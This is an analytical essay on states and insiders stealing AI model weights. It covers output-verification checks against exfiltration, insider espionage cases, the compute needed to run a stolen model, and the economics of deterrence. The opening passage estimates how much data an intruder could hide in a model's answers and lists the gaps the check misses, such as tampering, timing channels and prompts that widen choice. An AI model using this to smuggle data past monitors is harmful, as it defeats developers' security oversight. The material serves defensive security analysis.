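The checking server reads the existing answer instead of writing a new one. If a new answer differed by a single word, everything after that word could differ too, and the comparison would be useless. Reading also uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing.

Even an honest server doesn't match the prediction perfectly. Computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers depends on how busy they are, so the probabilities vary slightly from one run to the next. In the experiments, this left the choice open at about 2% of positions. An intruder who wants to avoid being flagged can hide data only at those positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of them, the hidden message carries on average at most

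0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token.

Without any checks, an intruder willing to send gibberish could use every token in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token could carry 17 bits, 850 times as much as with the checks. This simple estimate somewhat overstates the defence's effectiveness, because it assumes that the accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the intruder can't search through many possible answers for one with an unusual number of open choices.

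Rinberg and colleagues also measured a worst case that doesn't depend on those assumptions. They ran four open-weight models, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. At each position, they counted every token the check would have allowed, as if an intruder could fully exploit each one. For the largest model, the intruder could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text's capacity. At that limit, at most 5 of the 1,000 gigabytes that the service sends out each day could be stolen weights, which gives the earlier estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

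Those extra days give the developer more chances to find the intruder by other means. If its other defences have a 1% chance of exposing the intrusion each day, the intruder has a 99% chance of going undetected for one day but only a 13% chance of going undetected for 200.

The figure of 200 days is for a thief who sends the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights first makes the theft considerably faster.

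False alarms could be a practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1% in their summary and as 0.01% in their list of results. If a developer checked a billion tokens a day, the first figure would allow up to ten million false flags and the second about 100,000. No security team could investigate that many flags individually, even at the lower rate. It would have to add up the flags for each user, machine or period and investigate the unusual totals. The best way to do this depends on how the intruder spreads out the theft, which the team doesn't know in advance.

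The method also covers only theft through the text of the model's answers, and it assumes that the intruder can't tamper with the log or the checking server. It would miss a stolen backup, a drive carried out of the building, or a signal hidden in the timing of the answers. An intruder might find prompts that leave the choice open at many more than 2% of positions. The models in the experiments were also far smaller than the ones a state would most want to steal.

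Still, a developer has a good reason to use the method even if it never expects a theft, because the same check reveals bugs that make a server give wrong answers.

### Spies and insiders

An employee with enough access may be able to steal the weights without smuggling them out through a model's answers. RAND's experts disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. SL2 doesn't protect against insiders at all.

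Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning at a hearing on 21 July 2026. They said that US agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that if you were China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had taken resources from tracking Chinese spies inside American firms.

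The White House had told the national security agencies to help protect advanced AI. But Defense One noted that the White House hadn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had set up for quantum technology.

Feith, who testified at a later hearing, said that employees of AI companies travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors. He considered this openness both a source of American innovation and a weakness. He wanted the government to share classified warnings with the companies and help them vet their staff. His example of an insider was Linwei Ding, who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information from Google.

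A more recent case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device in a San Francisco conference room that the company used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

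Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not espionage. Prosecutors allege he used AI chatbots to help build and conceal a recorder, with requests about speech-triggered recording and an encrypted memory card. OpenAI says it also used AI to identify him, and it has fired him. The engineer is a Saudi national, and his lawyer denies suggestions of foreign involvement. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

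A recorder in a meeting room could have captured what executives said about unreleased models, training methods or the company's security, though not a model's weights. Some of what they said would help a thief decide what to steal and how.

The case also shows a problem with protecting only the weights. At SL3, RAND calls for routine, meticulous searches for unauthorised devices in the places where a developer stores its weights. Those searches would not normally cover a conference room, even though the people in it may know more about the model than anyone in the data centre.

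A state that relies on an insider runs a risk it can avoid with hackers at home, because the police can usually reach the insider. This arrest came nine days after the discovery, whereas charges against hackers abroad have sometimes taken years. The prospect of a quick arrest should make insiders harder or more expensive to recruit, though it won't discourage someone who acts out of conviction or under blackmail.

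### The chips a thief would need

According to RAND, a thief that has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together. It is easier to steal than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them.

RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (It converted this to about $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.) At that price, a thousand intelligence analysts who each used a million tokens a day would cost their agency about $5,000 a day. Newer models may well cost more, but even $50,000 a day is a small sum for an intelligence service. For a state under American export controls, getting the chips is a bigger obstacle than the cost of running the model.

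A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the use. Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least 13 of them just to hold the model, and in practice about 16. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² in total. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it manages a tenth of that, which allows for how inefficiently chips generate text, it produces

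10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹²) = 50 tokens per second.

The table applies this figure to four invented uses. Many real models use only part of their weights for each token, so they would need fewer chips, but the proportions would be similar.

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens per second | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hacking agents working at once | 400 | 16, because of the memory |
| A thousand analysts using a million tokens each per day | 12,000 | 230 |
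| Ten thousand AI research agents running without a break | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| A public service with 100 million users, at 10,000 tokens each per day | 12 million | 230,000 |

The attackers in Taiwan used at most eight agents at one time. A state could run an operation of that size on a stolen model with two ordinary AI servers. The analysts would need more chips at busy hours than the average in the table, but still far fewer than a public service would.

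A state that can't obtain 230,000 chips can't run the large public service anyway, so the prospect of a lineage test adds little deterrence. Neither chip limits nor the test does much to stop a state from using the weights for intelligence analysis or a small hacking unit, so keeping the weights from leaving the developer matters most for these uses.

Secret uses that need a great deal of computing fall between these extremes. Ten thousand research agents would occupy a large data centre. Producing a trillion tokens of training data on the analysts' 230 chips would take almost three years, by which time the stolen model would be obsolete. Chip limits can reduce the value of these uses even if nobody discovers the theft.

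This could change a state's decision. In the earlier table of four states, the leading rival valued secret use at 6 units and public use at 3, and would have stolen the weights however good the lineage tests were. Suppose half of the 6 units came from automated research and training data, and a chip shortage ruled out both of these uses as well as the public service. The theft would then be worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units on average and cost 1.5, so the rival would no longer attempt it.

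Estimates of China's chip shortage vary. Feith, who supports tight export controls, told the committee that the leading American AI chips were about five times as powerful as China's best. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei might produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He wanted to prevent China from getting around the controls by buying, renting, smuggling or stealing chips, or by building its own equivalents. The November 2026 rule on overseas computing restricts renting, but at the July hearing Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, criticised the Trump administration for making it easier to sell advanced chips to China.

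Even on Feith's figures, a state could still run a small secret programme. If annual American production were equivalent to ten million H100s, 1% of that would be 100,000, more than 400 times what the thousand analysts need. An agency using chips a fifth as powerful would need about 1,200 of them. It might not need any new chips, because it could reassign those running the state's own, weaker models.

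A shortage of chips also makes theft more attractive, because it makes training a comparable model harder. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ChatBIT, training a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take 10,000 H100s almost a year at 40% of their top speed. A state that can't spare 10,000 chips for a year may still be able to spare 230, and stealing the weights would let it skip the training. Chip limits thus reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model but also make it harder for the thief to train its own, so they will discourage theft only where the first effect is larger.

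## How much to rely on detection after the fact

Developers and governments have limited money and few people who understand both AI and espionage. They can use these resources to prevent the theft of weights, or to find and punish thieves afterwards. Legal economists have studied a similar choice about accidents. A government can order a factory to install safety equipment, or it can let the factory decide and make the factory pay for any harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine which approach works better: what the authority and the private parties each know about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

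Lineage detection resembles liability, because both act only after the harm is done, and security resembles safety regulation. The comparison is loose, because Shavell wrote about accidents, whereas theft is deliberate. A regulator can also give orders to a factory but not to a foreign intelligence service, so prevention has to work through the developer. But for both accidents and theft, a lot depends on whether the prospect of a later penalty changes behaviour beforehand.

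### Shavell's tests applied to weight theft

Liability's main attraction is that it leaves the choice of precautions to whoever knows most about the risk. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that each party knows how much harm it could cause, while the regulator knows only how the risk varies across parties and has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average party, so it is too strict for safe parties and too lax for dangerous ones. A single security standard for AI developers would likewise burden small companies whose models no state wants to steal and leave the developer of the best model underprotected.

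A state that steals model weights knows better than anyone what they are worth to it, but this is not a reason to prefer liability, because the developer doesn't want its model stolen however highly the state values it. Such knowledge is a good reason to prefer liability for a factory, because society wants the factory to keep running if its benefits exceed the harm. The knowledge that matters for defence is split between the developer, which knows its own network, and the government, which knows more about the attackers. Sharing intelligence with AI companies is most useful before a theft, and the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* gave it the second-highest importance score of 68 projects.

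Shavell's test of ability to pay also favours prevention. As Faure, Visscher and Weber (2022), in *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services*, explain, liability loses force when the harm exceeds a party's wealth, because the party can't lose more than it has. In Shavell's model, a party that causes harm expects to pay

chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and its assets.

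A company that could do $100 million of harm, but has only $20 million and a 50% chance of being sued, expects to pay $10 million if it causes that harm. It will therefore take only as much care as if the harm were $10 million.

The punishment a state faces is limited by what other governments can and will impose, and seldom by its ability to pay. They can take little more from a state that is already heavily sanctioned, and penalties on a large trading partner also hurt the countries that impose them. After the distillation campaigns of 2026, the US government threatened sanctions but imposed none for the copying itself. When a company cannot pay a fine, regulators can use other penalties, such as prison, but prison is no threat to an intelligence officer who stays in their own country.

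Faure and colleagues give three reasons why the party at fault may escape a lawsuit: the harm is spread thinly over many victims, the cause is hard to prove, or the damage appears long after the act. The first doesn't apply to a developer that has lost its best model, because it is a single victim with a very large loss, although it may still prefer to keep quiet. The other two apply fully, because a match doesn't show how the weights left the developer, and the derivative may surface years later or never. With the less favourable of the earlier figures, a derivative that did surface would lead to a penalty only about 5% of the time.

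Only the cost of running each system favours detection. Liability costs money mainly when somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to keep writing standards and checking compliance. Shavell (2012) adds that a rule triggered by harm is cheaper to enforce, so enforcers can afford to examine behaviour in more detail. Likewise, a government that runs lineage tests only on models it has reason to suspect can use every available method on each one and avoid most of the false alarms that would come from screening hundreds. Security measures, by contrast, have to be kept up every day for every copy of the weights, whether or not anybody attacks.

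Shavell's model also shows when to combine regulation with liability. Liability adds nothing to regulation if the chance of a lawsuit or the ability to pay is low enough, but using both is best if they are higher and still imperfect. Similarly, punishing public use later adds nothing against a state whose secret uses alone justify the theft. For a middle power that depends on American technology, combining prevention with later punishment makes sense.

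In the model, combining regulation with liability also saves money, because the regulator can relax its standard when liability makes the more dangerous parties take extra care. Developers of AI models probably can't save money this way. In the earlier examples, lineage detection deterred a middle power but not the leading rival, which was better at stealing. A developer's security has to stop the rival too, so good lineage tests don't justify spending less on security.

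### A copy can't be recalled

The owner of stolen weights can't get them back, a further difference that Shavell's list leaves out. A court can order a thief to return a painting, and an oil company can clean up at least part of a spill. But punishing a state for stealing weights affects only what it and other states do next. Meanwhile, the state can make more copies, and somebody else can steal one. A careful intelligence service might keep a model secret for two years and then lose it to criminals, who would have no reason to keep any safeguards on it.

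A thief can keep a stolen model permanently, but how much this matters depends on how far ahead the model is. If free models catch up in eight months, the thief's advantage ends then. A model that can break into hospitals' computers will still be able to do so after that ability becomes common, but by then defenders may have had time to prepare. Theft takes that time away from them. The argument for prevention is therefore strongest for an unreleased model well ahead of the rest.

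A model's lead shrinks with time, so security is worth having even if it only delays a theft. By the time a delayed penalty arrives, the state has already had most of the benefit.

### What each kind of spending buys

The two hypothetical states from the earlier cost-benefit example can illustrate the choice facing a government with a fixed budget. One state has secret uses for the model worth 10 units, the other has secret uses worth 2, and each has a 40% chance of success if it tries to steal it. A state that sells a derivative publicly is punished 10% of the time. Both states try, so the expected number of successful thefts is 0.8. Suppose the government can pay to raise the chance of punishment to 20%, to cut each state's chance of success to 30%, or to do both.

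| What the government pays for | State with valuable secret uses | Other state | Expected successful thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Tries | Tries | 0.8 |
| Punishment 20% of the time | Tries | Doesn't try | 0.4 |
| Success 30% of the time | Tries | Doesn't try | 0.3 |
| Both | Tries | Doesn't try | 0.3 |

Better detection and punishment prevent almost as many thefts as better security does, so if they are much cheaper, they are the better first purchase. The second state is only just deterred in either case, so slightly different numbers would change this result. But better detection and punishment can't prevent more thefts than that. Even if punishment were certain, the expected number of thefts would stay at 0.4, because the state with valuable secret uses would still steal the model and hide it. More security would keep lowering the number, and that state would also give up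 once its chance of success fell below about 12%.

The two kinds of spending also reinforce each other here. If punishment were likely enough to make public use unprofitable, the state with valuable secret uses would give up once its chance of success fell to 15%, rather than 12%. A developer's security could then be slightly worse and still deter it.

### Reasons to keep testing

Lineage detection is a poor substitute for security against the best state attackers (RAND's SL5), because the states that can defeat today's security are also the ones most likely to have valuable secret uses for the weights. The most obvious reason to keep it is that tests are available now, while SL5 may still be years away. Until then, developers can get more for their money by cutting the number of people with access and limiting how much data leaves their servers.

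Once a model has surfaced, a comparison may also take only a few minutes on one graphics card. Even then, finding out who took the weights could require years of work by investigators and informants. Planting a secret mark and depositing a dated hash in advance are still worth the trouble.

A match could be enough for governments to ban a stolen derivative from their markets. If the developer can show that it never licensed or released the weights, a government can ban the derivative without the hardest step in the argument for deterrence, which is proving which state stole the weights, or whether a state was involved at all. Suppose a derivative that surfaces is banned 70% of the time, compared with about 33% for the penalty on a state in the original six-step example. If the countries that join the ban account for 60% of the 4 units that public use is worth, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.6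 × 4, or about 1.7 units.

A state could evade the ban by using the model only in secret or by selling a model distilled from it. Even with the ban, its domestic market might be large enough to make a product worthwhile. The greater danger is that a false match would shut out an honest competitor, an outcome a developer might welcome. A government could reduce that risk by banning a model only after independent examiners had compared the weights, and by treating similar answers only as grounds for that examination.

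Lineage tests may also alert a developer to a break-in it never noticed, which could be valuable even if nobody is punished. Suppose an intruder has lasting access to the systems of a developer that finishes a new model every six months. In three years, the intruder could take six models. If a derivative of one of them goes on sale after a year and the developer recognises it, the developer can look for how the intruder got in and may prevent the theft of the other four.

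Publicizing a lineage test helps deter theft, but it also encourages thieves to keep their derivatives out of sight, which makes them harder to discover. Developers can get some deterrence and still preserve some chance of discovery by announcing that they mark their models without revealing the questions that bring out the mark.

Finally, tests can support agreements between states that want to show they are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a way for one party to become more confident that another is following the rules. A government that has promised not to use another country's weights might volunteer its public models for testing. Surfacing would not be a problem for those models, because the government wants outsiders to examine them.

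But a state that wanted to cheat would volunteer only its legitimate models for testing. The same report assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that examining public AI products would miss violations that never become public. Refusing to submit a model would look suspicious only if other states routinely submitted models of that kind, and states are unlikely to submit the models their intelligence agencies use. Testing can therefore make an agreement on commercial models more trustworthy, but it does little for one that covers secret use.

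Examiners would also have to avoid creating a new way to steal weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states have historically cared a great deal about keeping inspections from revealing security secrets. An examiner who needs the full weights of a state's best model is asking for the files the state most wants to protect. A short fingerprint would reveal much less but would be harder to verify.

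### Catching the break-in itself

A developer can also detect a theft while it is happening, by noticing the intruder or the data leaving its servers. This is much more likely than a lineage test to deter secret use, because the developer's chance of noticing the theft doesn't depend on whether the state plans to sell the model or only use it secretly.

The faster a thief extracts the weights, the less time the developer has to respond. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, or 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model, finishing before any human can intervene. If monitoring forces the thief to spread the theft over days or weeks, a security team has time to detect and stop it.

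If the team stops the theft halfway, the thief usually has no working model. In the cost-benefit example, early detection therefore lowers the thief's chance of success and can also make being caught breaking in more damaging. Both changes make theft less worthwhile, whether the thief plans to use the model secretly or publicly.

Even perfect lineage detection couldn't deter the state with secret uses worth 10 units. With a 10% chance of punishment for public use, its expected gain from an attempt was 3.62 units. If monitoring stops half of the thefts that would have succeeded, the chance of success falls from 40% to 20% and the expected gain falls to 1.06. If the state also has a 50% chance of being caught in the act, and loses 2.4 units on average when caught, its expected gain falls by another 1.2 to −0.14, so it no longer tries.

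The 2.4-unit penalty in this example is a weak assumption, because governments rarely punish failed espionage severely. Without it, monitoring would have to stop more than 70% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed to deter the state. Even so, the developer would keep its weights whenever monitoring stopped a theft, whether or not it deterred anyone.

Good security also makes a later lineage match more useful, because it shortens the list of suspects. If only three or four states could have defeated the security, investigators need much less additional evidence to identify the thief than if any competent criminal group could have done it, which would leave hundreds of suspects. A developer that neglects security because it trusts lineage tests will therefore make those tests less useful.

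Detecting a theft afterward still has some value because it can show the developer where security failed. For example, a match to one saved version of a model may lead the developer to an old backup that nobody had thought to protect.

### A promise of punishment

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a national deterrence strategy in which the United States would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of model weights and the sabotage of AI systems. Possible responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement would warn other states. No office is currently responsible for producing such a policy.

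The proposal narrowly ranked first in importance among the agenda's priorities, with an average score of 46.89 against 46.75 for intelligence sharing. The organisers calculated these averages by converting each expert's mark, from 1 to 5, into a score of −10, 0, 1, 10 or 100. With at most 14 experts taking part, an average of 46.89 is possible only if nine of them scored the proposal and four of those nine gave it the top mark. If one of those four had marked it one step lower, it would have ranked seventh. The experts also disagreed about it more than about the typical project.

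The promise of punishment scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness, outside the top ten. This measure divides importance by the effort required and by one more than the number of existing projects. Two ways of protecting weights in hardware scored far lower: 0.02 for confidential computing and 0.03 for a tamper-proof module to store and run the weights. A promise of punishment costs little compared with new hardware and needs no new technology. But the scores measure experts' opinions of each project and do not show that the promise would work.

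The strategy has several difficulties, according to the agenda. The American government often can't publish convincing proof of who carried out a cyber operation, so the strategy would have to specify how the government will act when the accused state denies everything. An overly rigid promise to respond could lead to escalation. If the government publicly declares certain models strategic assets, other states might also learn which models are worth stealing and infer that they are poorly protected.

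Because the public statement is vague, officials can respond proportionately, but a few clear commitments that the government always carries out would probably deter states more than a longer list of possible responses.

If sanctions follow only when a stolen model appears on the market, they will have the same gap as lineage detection. If they also follow a confirmed break-in, with evidence from the developer's logs or from intelligence, the threat extends to states that never intend to show anyone the model. The government would then have to treat as punishable some espionage it has usually accepted as normal, and expect other states to do the same to its own spies.

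### Security that blinds other states

Very tight security could also have a downside, since it could stop rival states from restraining each other's AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible future in which states do this by threatening sabotage. AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere with it. The agenda describes the stability of such an arrangement as uncertain.

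If American developers became secure against even the best intelligence services, China would know less about how advanced their models were. It might then assume the worst and speed up its own work, or attack a data centre because it could no longer spy there. The United States could react the same way if Chinese developers became that secure.

Arms control has long had a version of this problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against a race to build superintelligent AI, draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control often fails because any inspection that reveals enough to show a state is complying also reveals enough to endanger its security. The paper also cites a finding by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that this conflict is worse for technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Model weights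 are an extreme case because the same file serves both uses.

The worry is a weak argument against protecting weights in particular. Other states can learn much about a project from its chips, electricity use and buildings, and encrypting the weights hides none of these. But the strictest security measures also keep out spies who report on a project's progress, because a person who could describe the model might be able to steal it. States that wanted to reassure each other would need to replace some of that spying with information they chose to share. One precedent is the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed members to fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. A lineage test could add only a little to such an exchange, because it shows where a model came from but not how capable it is or what else the state is building.
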